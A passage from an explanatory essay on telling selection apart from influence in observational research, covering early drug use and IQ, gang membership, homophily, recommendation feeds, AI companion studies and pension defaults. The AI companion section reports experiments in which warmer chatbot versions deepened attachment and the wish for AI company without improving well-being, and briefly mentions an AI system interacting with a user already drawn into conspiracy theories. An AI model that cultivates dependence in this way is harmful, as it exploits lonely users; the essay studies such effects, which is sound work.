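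Rodriguez Rivera, Menken and colleagues (2025), in *Socioeconomic status and economic hardship attenuated the associations between early tobacco*, repeated the comparison, adjusting for income, parents' education and economic hardship. Of the children who had tried tobacco, 16% came from families earning $100,000 or more, compared with 41% of the others. Before this adjustment, the tobacco group scored 0.45 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of vocabulary and reading. Afterwards, none of the gaps in test scores was statistically significant, though some differences in surface area remained.

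In the ABCD Study, children from better-off families tend to have a larger cortical surface. Family income could therefore partly explain why the users, most of whom had sipped alcohol, appeared to have larger brains and the tobacco users smaller ones, regardless of what either substance does to the brain.

If the tobacco gap comes mostly from income and parental education, it is a case of selection, but on traits that researchers can measure and match on. In the same study, Rodriguez Rivera and colleagues paired each early user with one non-user matched on age, sex and race, and all the differences lost significance, with or without adjustment for family circumstances. But they did not match on income, and the pairing discarded about 99% of the non-users. The differences may have lost significance simply because about 110 pairs were too few to detect them.

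Dick, Hagler and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain*, recommend reporting such results both with and without adjustment for family circumstances. They would treat the unadjusted association as an upper bound on the part specific to the brain. This works when family background exaggerates the association, but the unadjusted figure can be too small when two errors partly cancel, as they did in the example of leaving school early.

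### Comparing twins when only one used the drug

No list of background traits is ever complete. A *co-twin* design deals with many of them at once by comparing twins of whom only one used the drug. The twin who abstained stands in for what the other would have been like without it. Suppose each twin's outcome is the sum of a part F that both share, a part u of their own, and the effect of the drug if they used it. Subtracting the abstaining twin's outcome from the user's gives

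(F + u₁ + effect) − (F + u₂) = effect + (u₁ − u₂).

The shared part cancels even though nobody measured it. For identical twins, it includes their genes, parents, home and year of birth. Non-identical twins share, on average, only half of the genes that vary between people, so some genetic differences remain in u₁ − u₂.

Comparing twins when only one has used a drug leaves in place any private differences that led that twin to use it. One twin may have been more impulsive, or made different friends at school. These differences can matter more than they would between strangers, because the design removes the twins' shared reasons for using the drug and leaves only the private ones, which is a form of bias amplification. Twins also influence each other, so one twin's drug use may affect the twin who abstains. Pairs in which only one twin used the drug are also uncommon, which makes the estimates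 imprecise.

Miller and colleagues cite research in which light drinkers with a heavy-drinking sibling had similarly reduced volumes in two brain regions. The light drinkers' own drinking can hardly explain the reduction.

The dispute over cannabis and IQ shows what the design can settle. IQ isn't a value, but researchers have tested it before and after cannabis use, sometimes decades apart. The best-known evidence comes from the Dunedin Study, which has followed 1,037 people in New Zealand since birth. Researchers tested their IQ several times between the ages of 7 and 13 and again at 38, and interviewed them about cannabis dependence five times from 18 onwards. People who were persistently dependent from adolescence to midlife lost eight IQ points. Power, Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) describe this loss as clinically significant in *Intelligence quotient decline following frequent or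 dependent cannabis use in youth*.

The loss depended on both persistence and an early start. The review *Age-related differences in the impact of cannabis use on the brain* reports that, among people who were dependent at three or more interviews, those first diagnosed before 18 lost 0.55 standard deviations (about eight points) more than those first diagnosed later. Among people with only one or two diagnoses, the age at first diagnosis made no difference.

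The Dunedin researchers compared each person's later score with their own earlier ones, so a lower starting IQ could not produce this result by itself. But something else in these people's lives, such as a troubled home or leaving school early, could have lowered their scores. Twins who grew up together share much of that. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* reports that Jackson and colleagues found cannabis-using twins did not lose significantly more IQ than their abstaining siblings. Madeline Meier, who had led the Dunedin analysis, also led a later twin study. According to *A Fine-Grained Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, it found that children with lower IQs were more likely to start using cannabis, and that even heavy use was not associated with IQ decline between ages 12 and 18.

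The main reply is that the twins had not used enough cannabis for long enough. In *Alcohol and Cannabis Use and the Developing Brain*, Lees, Debenham and Squeglia (2021) report that twins who used cannabis declined no more than co-twins who did not, but that people with very heavy use did decline. Age at follow-up also matters, because a twin tested at 18 cannot yet have been dependent for twenty years. Of the seven cohorts that Power and colleagues combined, only Dunedin followed people well beyond 18.

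This reply seems right but limited. The twin studies are good evidence that ordinary teenage use does not lower IQ by eight points, but they provide little evidence about decades of dependence. Evidence on long-term use is mixed. In *Cannabis Use and Age‐Related Changes in Cognitive Function*, a study of 5,162 Danish men over an average of 44 years, cannabis users lost 1.3 fewer IQ points than non-users, and years of frequent use generally made no significant difference. But the men were first tested in early adulthood, so the study would have missed any loss during adolescence, and the frequent users may not have been persistently dependent. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People*, a review by Sorkhou, Bedder and George (2021), found a negative relationship between cannabis use and IQ in only three of seven studies.

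Power and colleagues compared 808 frequent or dependent cannabis users with 5,308 people who had used little or none, across seven cohorts. The users' IQ fell by about two points relative to the others, but it had already been 0.15 standard deviations lower, or roughly 2.3 points, before they started. This earlier gap varied a lot between studies and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and Power and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of a difference. However, their best estimate of the earlier gap is at least as large as their estimate of the decline.

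Taking both estimates at face value, the gap after cannabis use would be

2.3 points (before use) + 2.0 points (decline) = 4.3 points.

A researcher who lacked the childhood tests and used the non-users as stand-ins for the users would estimate a loss of 4.3 points, about twice the true loss, even if cannabis caused the whole decline.

People who go on to use a drug can also start with higher scores than those who don't. In the British cohort described in *Are IQ and educational outcomes in teenagers related to their cannabis use*, users and non-users had similar IQs at 15. After the researchers adjusted for IQ at age eight, those who had used cannabis at least 50 times scored 2.9 points lower than those who had never used it, which suggests that the heavier users had higher IQs at eight.

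Adjusting for further traits, including the use of cigarettes, alcohol and other drugs, reduced the 2.9-point difference to 0.1. Adjusting for cigarette use had the largest effect. This removed a bias if teenagers who smoke cigarettes were falling behind for reasons other than cannabis, but it may have removed part of cannabis's own effect if using cannabis had led some of them to take up cigarettes. Matching gamblers on their present debts creates the same problem.

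### Changes that follow drug use

The evidence of change is better for personality than for discounting. Juchem, Bendau and colleagues (2024), in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, reviewed 55 studies that measured people's personalities more than once. All ten studies of alcohol and impulsivity linked drinking to changes in impulsivity, nearly always increases, and all five studies of nicotine found increases. Eleven of the 16 studies of alcohol and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, found increases. Most of the effects were small.

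Treatment seems to reverse some of this. Neuroticism fell in all six treatment studies that measured it, and in one of them it was still lower 15 months later. Conscientiousness rose in four of the five that measured it. But only four of the 17 treatment studies were randomized trials with a control group, and people often enter treatment when things are at their worst, so some would have improved without it.

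These results are compatible with the finding that smoking had no clear effect on discounting. Impulsivity questionnaires cover several traits, and Thorpe and colleagues found that discounting has a genetic correlation of 0.48 with failing to plan ahead but −0.10 with seeking excitement. A drug could therefore make people seek more excitement without changing how much they value money they would receive next month.

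Personality can also change without a change in values. Conscientiousness questionnaires are largely about behaviour, so a man who has begun to miss work because of his drinking will score lower even if he wants to keep his job as much as ever.

Heavy drinking may also change the brain. Lees and colleagues describe a study of 483 young Americans, most of whom had drunk little or nothing at the start. Those who became heavy drinkers over the next two years lost grey matter in the frontal lobes faster than the others, and the more they drank, the faster they lost it. Their frontal volumes had been no different from the others' before they began drinking heavily. But an analysis of 726 IMAGEN participants found that getting drunk more often was not associated with later differences in grey matter, while unusual brain development before drinking predicted more drunkenness. Lees and colleagues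 suggest that the findings may differ because the IMAGEN participants were younger and had not been drinking for as long.

Both explanations can therefore be true of the same person. In Juchem and colleagues' review, most of the studies that tested the direction of influence found that personality and substance use affected each other, with slightly more evidence that personality affected substance use. An impulsive teenager is more likely to start drinking heavily, and heavy drinking may then make him more impulsive.

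If so, without alcohol he would have been more impulsive than his matches but less impulsive than he is now. This holds only when the difference before use and the drug's effect run in the same direction. If the heavy cannabis users in the British cohort started out ahead and cannabis lowered their scores, then without cannabis their IQ at 15 would have been higher than both their actual IQ and that of the non-users.

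## Recruits, recommendation feeds and AI companions

### Whether gangs find delinquents or make them

Gang members commit more crimes than other boys, and criminologists have long asked whether this is because delinquent boys join gangs or because gang life makes boys delinquent. In *The Role of Juvenile Gangs in Facilitating Delinquent Behavior*, Terence Thornberry, Marvin Krohn and colleagues (1993) compared three models. In the selection model, future members already offend more than other boys, and membership doesn't increase their offending. In the facilitation model, they offend no more than other boys before joining, offend more while they belong, and drop back when they leave. The enhancement model combines the two.

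The models make different predictions about the years before, during and after gang membership, so the researchers used repeated interviews with the same boys from a long-running study of school pupils in Rochester, New York. Before joining, boys who became gang members had generally not offended more than boys who never joined. Their offending rose while they were members and fell after they left, most clearly for violence.

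In Rochester, then, boys outside the gangs were a reasonable guide to how members would have behaved if they had not joined. The same comparison would have been misleading in Pittsburgh, where Rachel Gordon and colleagues (2004) found, in *Antisocial Behavior and Youth Gang Membership*, that boys who joined gangs were already more delinquent than other boys and became more so after joining. Without earlier records, a researcher would have blamed the gangs for a difference that partly existed before the boys joined.

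The fall in offending after boys leave a gang is weaker evidence of the gang's influence than the rise after they join. A boy may leave because he has found a job or a girlfriend, either of which could have reduced his offending anyway. Offending is also an imperfect measure of values, since a boy may steal because his friends expect it while wanting much the same things from life as before.

### Why friends are alike

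A gang influences a boy largely through his friends, and people tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call *homophily*. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011), Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argue that observational data cannot generally separate homophily from influence between friends.

Suppose half the boys in a school love risk, each boy's best friend shares his attitude to risk, and nobody influences anybody. In any year, a boy who loves risk has a 60% chance of betting, and any other boy has a 20% chance. A researcher who can't observe love of risk compares boys whose best friend bet last year with boys whose best friend did not. Of the boys whose friend bet, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% love risk. Of the others, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33% do. This year, 50% of the boys whose friend bet will bet, compared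 with 33% of the rest. Having a friend who bets appears to raise a boy's chance of betting by 17 percentage points, even though friends have no influence in this example.

Adjusting for each boy's own past betting hardly helps. Among boys who did not bet last year, 44% of those whose friend bet that year will bet this year, compared with 28% of those whose friend did not. The gap is still 16 points. A year without betting is only a rough sign that a boy dislikes risk, and his friend's betting is further evidence about the same hidden trait.

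Shalizi and Thomas show that this problem arises whenever an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and how they later behave. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-sided friendships, in which Tom names Jack as a friend but Jack does not name Tom. They reasoned that it would be a sign of influence if Jack's behaviour predicted Tom's better than Tom's predicted Jack's. Shalizi and Thomas found that homophily can produce the same asymmetry. Measuring the hidden trait would solve the problem. So would randomizing what people see of their friends' activity, as researchers at Facebook have done.

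A manipulated man's friends are appealing matches because they probably resemble him in ways that no questionnaire covers, but they may have been influenced too. Friends who share a gambler's love of risk may well have come across the same betting apps, and he may have influenced those who haven't.

### Three groups around a recruitment workshop

Researchers usually have to guess who has met an influence and resisted it, but a recruitment workshop has a list of who attended. The sociologist Eileen Barker used such lists to study the Unification Church, whose critics accused it of brainwashing young people. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she reported on about a thousand people who had attended the church's residential workshops near London in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and many of those who did soon left. Barker compared members with attendees who had not joined and with outsiders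 of similar age and background.

Comparing everyone who attended with outsiders shows what sort of person accepts an invitation to a religious weekend. Comparing joiners with the other attenders, who heard the same lectures, shows what sort of person is persuaded to join. Neither comparison directly shows what the joiners would have valued without the church. To learn that, Barker would have needed people who were never invited but would have joined if they had been.

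The low rate of joining is strong evidence that the workshops could not overpower whoever attended, but much weaker evidence that the joiners chose freely. An influence that works on one person in ten may still overpower that person. Barker also found that people who seemed unusually weak or suggestible tended to turn the church down or leave it quickly. Members often came from respectable homes that had taught them to value duty and service.

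If that upbringing made them susceptible, it probably also affected their uninfluenced values. Some might otherwise have become missionaries or nurses. Using non-joiners as matches would then exaggerate how much the church had changed its members. Barker's evidence about their upbringing is also limited, because members described their childhoods after joining, when they had a new view of what those childhoods had been leading up to.

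### Viewers who already had the taste

A recommendation feed adapts to each viewer, unlike a workshop that gives everyone much the same lectures. If a man watches extremist videos and the site offers him more, his viewing history reflects both his own preferences and the site's recommendations.

In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020 and combined it with survey answers. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who had already expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

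This suggests the taste mostly came before the viewing, at least during the study. But YouTube was 15 years old by then, so some participants may have become resentful partly by watching it, in which case the earlier survey was not a true baseline. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote fewer borderline videos, so the feed Chen and colleagues observed may have been milder than the one some viewers had watched for years.

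Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) constructed a counterfactual directly in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. They programmed bots to watch the same videos, in the same order, as real users had, so that YouTube would base its recommendations on the same history. From a chosen point, one bot kept copying the real user, while others followed the recommendations according to fixed rules. Any difference between what the first bot and the others then watched came from the user's own choices.

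On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users did, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. These people seem to have sought out more of it than YouTube offered them.

A bot can simulate what an account would have played but not what its owner would have valued, because it has no opinions for the videos to change. It also starts from a real person's history, which earlier recommendations may have shaped, much as Bob had already converted to conspiracy theories when Carroll and colleagues' AI system first interacted with him.

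In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues randomly varied how slanted the recommendations were in experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube. This changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. The result is good evidence about brief exposure to slanted videos, but poor evidence about the effects of watching them for years.

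### Who seeks an AI companion

AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in comparable student populations. The students were already using Replika when they were surveyed, so it could have caused some of their loneliness. It seems more likely that much of the gap existed beforehand, because these apps promise relief from loneliness.

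A study that follows users over time can still have this selection problem if it starts too late. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain most of the association.

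Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but everyone in the study was already using Character.AI, which may already have affected their well-being. They also measured chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone whose marriage had recently broken up might have been seeing fewer people, feeling worse and talking more to a chatbot, without the chatbot having caused any of it.

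People who have never used AI for company are also becoming harder to find. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of a representative sample of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. De Freitas cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, so those who haven't may be an increasingly unusual group.

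### A matched study of Replika users

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to match companion users. They found 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika forum on Reddit. They collected each person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They drew comparison users from forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and two forums about films and cute animals. The users from the film and animal forums had not posted about AI assistants.

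Yuan and colleagues then estimated each person's propensity score from traits in their earlier posts. These included how often they posted, the 500 most common words in their posts, and how often their language suggested depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. This is a much more detailed match than one on age and schooling. The researchers sorted people into 100 bands by score, then dropped people with extreme scores and any band with fewer than five users from either group. Matching kept 1,984 Replika users, 57% of the original group, and may have excluded those with the strongest attachments.

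Finally, they compared changes over time, in a method known as *difference-in-differences*. The estimate is

(change among Replika users) − (change among matched users).

The share of posts with suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points more among Replika users than in the control groups. For loneliness, the difference was 0.44 to 0.58 points. Signs of depression and stress also rose relative to all three groups. But not every measure got worse. For example, the users' language focused more on other people, which Yuan and colleagues treat as a good sign.

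Subtracting each group's starting level removes any fixed difference between the groups, including differences that nobody measured. A man who has always been gloomier than his matches does not bias the result. What remains is

effect of Replika + (drift of Replika users − drift of matched users),

where drift means the change that would have occurred without a companion. The method gives the right answer only if the two drifts are equal. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends in the year before, but people often seek a companion because something has just changed. One man whom they interviewed had lost his partner and modelled a chatbot girlfriend on a celebrity who resembled her. His posts would probably have become sadder that year with or without the chatbot. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such events.

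In their results, the mean change in loneliness is barely above zero for Replika users (0.03) but negative for all three control groups (between −0.30 and −0.47). Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the matched users becoming less lonely. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Someone from the film forum who posted about loneliness as often as a typical Replika user may have been having an unusually bad year, and would probably have a better one next. A Replika user with the same record may have been having an ordinary year. Matching makes the two look alike at the start, but each then drifts back towards what is normal for them. For suicidal language, the change among Replika users was larger (0.12), so this explanation accounts for less of the gap.

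The starting date is also uncertain because people can use Replika for months before they write about it, so the "before" year may include some of its effects. And joining a forum where people discuss their feelings could change what someone posts more than how they feel.

The results also depended on the comparison group. After matching, symptoms of anxiety were about 20% less common among Replika users than among the voice-assistant group, but the differences from the other two groups were not statistically significant. Comparing Replika users with users of ordinary chatbots helps to separate the effect of a companion from that of AI in general, while the film and animal forums show how Reddit users were changing over the same period. The right comparison group would be people who wanted an artificial companion and didn't have one, but none of the three groups consists of such people.

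### Assigning people to a companion

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, avoided self-selection into companion use by randomly assigning 183 paid volunteers either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering friendships, family and belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and two weeks, but not after three.

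The word-game group contained, on average, the same share of people susceptible to Replika as the Replika group did, although nobody knew who those people were. Yuan and colleagues could not guarantee such an equal share with any of their control groups.

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot does not randomize how they respond to it. Volunteers who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater and more positive impact on their relationships. But the study did not assign them that view, and the volunteers who most wanted company at the start were the most likely to hold it. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike may have been people who get more out of any conversation. They scored no better than the others on the social health scale.

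The same limit applies to a larger 2025 trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a ChatGPT-like assistant for four weeks, either by typing or by talking to a neutral or an engaging voice, and also varied whether the conversations were personal. None of these conditions had a significant overall effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

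Fang and colleagues randomized the voice and the topic but let participants choose how much they used the chatbot, so that last result isn't randomized evidence that heavy use is harmful. Their comparison of heavy and light users is as open to selection as Yuan and colleagues' comparison, and it lacks the year of earlier posts that Yuan and colleagues had. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of chatting was better or worse than four weeks without it.

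Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, compared a session with an AI companion to doing nothing, watching videos or talking to a person, and followed another group for a week. In his 2026 review, De Freitas reports that companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. Over the week, each day's use brought relief again, but the relief did not build up.

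### Why the studies can disagree and both be right

On the face of it, Yuan and colleagues found harm where Guingrich and Graziano found nothing. The two studies measured different things in different people, however. The randomized trial estimated

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

the average effect on volunteers of being given Replika, where Y is an outcome such as loneliness. The matched study aimed at

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1],

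the average effect on people who had taken it up for themselves, with W here marking the Replika users. A companion could do nothing for most volunteers and still harm the people who go looking for one.

The amount of exposure also differed greatly. Ten minutes a day for 21 days comes to three and a half hours. Yuan and colleagues followed people for a year after they had started writing publicly about their companion, and some of those people had presumably spent three and a half hours with it in a single evening. De Freitas's results suggest one way duration could matter. If the relief from each conversation is gone by the next day, a user might feel better every evening for a year and be no less lonely at the end of the year.

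An average can also hide an effect on a few people. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 65 people from the chatbot group answered a follow-up survey, and only six of them (9%) were still using it regularly. Suppose Replika had affected only people like these six, making them lonelier by half a standard deviation. The group's average loneliness would have risen by 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.05 standard deviations. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.31 standard deviations, so the trial had almost no chance of detecting this rise.

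Serious attachment may be rarer still, at least to general-purpose chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two such people.

This makes the findings compatible, but the matched study could still be wrong. Its results would look the same if companions were harmless and lonely people had started using them just as their lives were getting worse. The trials are fairly good evidence that a few weeks of light use does not make most adults much lonelier. For people who choose a companion and keep it for a year, nobody has yet separated the effect of the companion from the reasons for wanting one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field,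 calls for studies that can do so.

### Whether vulnerable people use AI more or are changed more

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use. The report raises the concern that people with mental health problems may both use chatbots more and be more likely to have their symptoms made worse. It also says there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

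If vulnerability drives heavier use, heavy users would do worse than light users even if chatbots had no effect, and this alone could explain Fang and colleagues' result. If vulnerable people are also easier to harm, the result would reflect both a prior difference and a real effect. The second possibility has less support so far. Guingrich and Graziano divided their chatbot group by loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The 31 more vulnerable people did not report a greater impact on their relationships than the other 47, but groups that small would have revealed only a large difference.

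Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for traits that predict problematic use. They followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week chatbot experiment in 2024, and asked about problems such as being preoccupied with AI or struggling to control their use. Age was the only personal characteristic reliably associated with problematic use, among a set that also included gender, education, mental health, loneliness and impulsivity.

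That result is consistent with 90% of student Replika users being lonely, because loneliness could lead people to try a companion without making them more likely to lose control of their use. Similarly, a taste for risk seemed to matter more for trying opioids than for becoming dependent on them. But a sample of 114 is too small to settle this, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of loneliness.

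People's reasons for turning to AI did predict problematic use. Those who scored higher on wanting company, escape, entertainment or practical help from it had more problems a year later, especially if they used it to manage their feelings. Most lists of matching traits leave out such motives. Two lonely women of 25 with the same schooling would count as a good match, even if one turned to AI for help with her job applications and the other to avoid thinking about them.

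Motives are difficult to match on, however. Suh and colleagues measured them at the end of the original experiment, after 69 of the 114 participants had spent five weeks talking to a chatbot about their emotions on the researchers' instructions. Some of them may have acquired a motive they did not have before. People who have never used a chatbot also can't easily say why they would use one.

### Coming to want a chatbot's company

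The closest thing to a value in this research is how much people want the company of a chatbot or of other people, since loneliness and low mood are not values. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change how much people want a chatbot's company. They adjusted one AI model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

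People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the warmer versions and rose over the month. People given the warmer versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from addiction research.

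Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, so differences in who seeks a companion cannot explain these results. The choice of comparison group still matters for estimating V(0). People who talked to a cold chatbot for a month show what the others would have wanted had they done the same. People who had only one conversation are closer to being uninfluenced, though a third of the main sample had used AI for company or support before the trial.

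The averages also don't show what any one user would have wanted. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a young woman who no longer saw the need for a circle of friends. "I feel like Replika is enough for me," she told them, adding that she had tried to put human company first but it never really worked. A researcher might match her with other women of her age who have few friends and have never used a companion. Some of them would badly want more friends, while others would be content. If the contented ones are more likely to find a chatbot sufficient, the group's average would overstate how much she would have wanted friends without Replika.

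## What matching must assume, in two studies of savers and soda drinkers

Economists who study milder influences than AI companions make the same kind of comparison as the one for the young Replika user. They use the choices of people without a bias to estimate what biased people would choose if they didn't have it. Two studies explain the reasoning in enough detail to show how much of the answer comes from the assumptions. One is about employees whose pension saving depended on a default, and the other about American households that buy sugary drinks.

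### Employees who ignored the default

Until April 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm had to sign up to join its pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both rules, it added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary. Enrolment was 49.1% among people hired under the opt-in rule and 85.9% among those hired under the opt-out rule.

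Goldin and Reck used these records, which Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had analysed earlier, to estimate how many employees preferred to be in the plan. (The figures here come from their 2018 working paper; the article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.) They call an employee consistent if he would make the same choice under either rule. Consistent employees are resistant to the default, and employees who would take whichever option is the default are susceptible to it.

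Nobody can tell which employees are which, because each was hired only once, under one rule. But Goldin and Reck can work out the size of each group if no employee does the opposite of whatever the default is. They call this assumption, which their data-sharing example also needed, *frame monotonicity*. Anyone who signed up under the opt-in rule went against the default, so he would also have been in the plan under the opt-out rule. Likewise, the 14.1% who opted out would have stayed out under the opt-in rule. If the people hired before and after the change were alike, then

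consistent employees = 49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2%

share of them who prefer to enrol = 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7%.

The remaining 36.8% of employees follow the default.

The calculation also assumes that the rule did not change what employees wanted. Some might have taken automatic enrolment as advice from their employer. If so, colleagues hired earlier should have moved their contributions towards the 3% default, but they did not. Madrian and Shea also found that the two sets of recruits had similar measured traits.

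Frame monotonicity is harder to check. Enrolment was higher under the opt-out rule in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by pay, age, sex and race. A fall in any group would have disproved the assumption, but a rise in all of them does not prove it, since each group could contain a few contrarians, who would enrol under the opt-in rule and leave under the opt-out rule. They would add equally to the 49.1% who enrolled under opt-in and the 14.1% who left under opt-out, which would pull the estimate towards one half. If 5% of employees were contrarians, the true share of consistent employees who prefer to enrol would be 44.1 / 53.2, or 83%. The estimate of 77.7% is therefore a minimum if monotonicity fails.

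Finally, Goldin and Reck assume that consistent employees want what they choose. This would be wrong for someone who stays out of the plan under either rule out of impatience and later regrets it. In all four groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent employees preferred not to enrol. Impatience could explain this, but the employer's contributions also became the employee's own only after two years, so people who expected to leave soon had less reason to join. Goldin and Reck found that the groups keenest on enrolling were also the most likely to be at the firm two years later, a very close relationship (R² above 90%). This supports the second explanation, though impatient people may also change jobs more often.

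### Extending the result to default-followers

None of this shows what default-followers want. Anywhere from none to all of them could prefer to enrol, so the share of all employees who prefer to enrol is between 49.1% and 85.9%. Without assuming monotonicity, the range widens to 35% to 100%.

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume that default-followers have the same preferences as consistent employees, so that 77.7% of them would prefer to enrol. This is doubtful, because traits that affect whether people follow a default may also affect what they prefer. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way to Nudge*, gives the example of a driver who has bought car insurance many times. He is less likely to accept the default cover, but he is also likely to be older and to think differently about risk. People who are short of money may have less attention for resisting a default, and may also have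 different plans for retirement.

In the pension data, groups with more consistent employees were generally keener on the plan. With other measured traits held equal, employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely than the lower earners to prefer enrolling. Default-followers are therefore probably less keen on the plan than consistent employees, unless the pattern reverses within groups, which Goldin and Reck consider a remote possibility.

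Matching adjusts for differences that the firm recorded. It requires what Goldin and Reck call *conditional consistency independence*, which means that among employees with the same measured traits, those who follow the default have the same preferences on average as those who do not. This is the unconfoundedness assumption applied to following a default rather than to being captured.

Goldin shows the steps with invented numbers for a firm where 60% of employees are college graduates:

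| | Graduates | Others | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol under opt-in | 56% | 16% | 40% |
| Enrol under opt-out | 66% | 76% | 70% |
| Follow the default | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Consistent employees who prefer to enrol | 62% | 40% | 57% |

Only a fifth of the default-followers are graduates, because graduates rarely follow the default. If default-followers have the same preferences as consistent employees with the same education, the share who prefer to enrol is

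0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 40% = 44.4%.

Matching has turned a majority in favour of enrolling into a majority against it. If the firm wanted a default that suited the people who follow it, it would therefore choose a different one after matching.

In the real data, matching on pay, age, sex and race gives an estimate of 70.9%, about seven points below the figure for consistent employees. Goldin and Reck point out that this estimate is too high if, among employees with the same recorded traits, the cleverer ones are both less likely to follow the default and keener to save.

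The firm's data leave out traits that seem to matter. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* linked employers' retirement records to a survey and found that financial literacy helped to predict who made an active choice under an opt-in rule. Under automatic enrolment, the most important behavioural trait was present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes. Pay and age are only rough guides to either trait. Goldin acknowledges that people who look identical in the data may differ in psychological ways that affect both their preferences and how easily a default sways them. He adds that researchers could in principle match on psychological tests, past choices, or even genomes and brain scans.

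### If people follow the default when they care least

Better records would not fix the estimate if what separates the two groups is how much they care. Suppose that thinking about the pension plan takes effort, and that an employee makes the effort only if enough is at stake. Let Δ be how much better off she would be in the plan than out of it (negative if she would be worse off), and let γ be the cost of the effort. Then she

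- enrols under either rule if Δ > γ,
- stays out under either rule if Δ < −γ,
- follows the default if Δ lies in between.

Goldin and Reck fitted a model of this kind, in which employees with the same measured traits all have the same γ and their values of Δ follow a bell curve. The fitted model implies that only 56.1% of default-followers prefer to enrol.

A rough version of the calculation, treating all employees as one group, shows where the lower figure comes from. The bell curve must have 49.1% of its area above γ and 14.1% below −γ. That fixes its centre at 0.53 standard deviations above zero and γ at 0.55 standard deviations. About 70.1% of the curve then lies above zero, so 70.1% of all employees prefer to enrol. Subtracting the 49.1% who enrol under either rule leaves 21.0%, out of the 36.8% who follow the default:

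21.0 / 36.8 = 57%.

In this model, default-followers are people for whom the plan makes little difference, and they divide more evenly for and against it than people with strong views do. Assuming that default-followers resemble consistent employees gives 77.7% from the same two enrolment rates.

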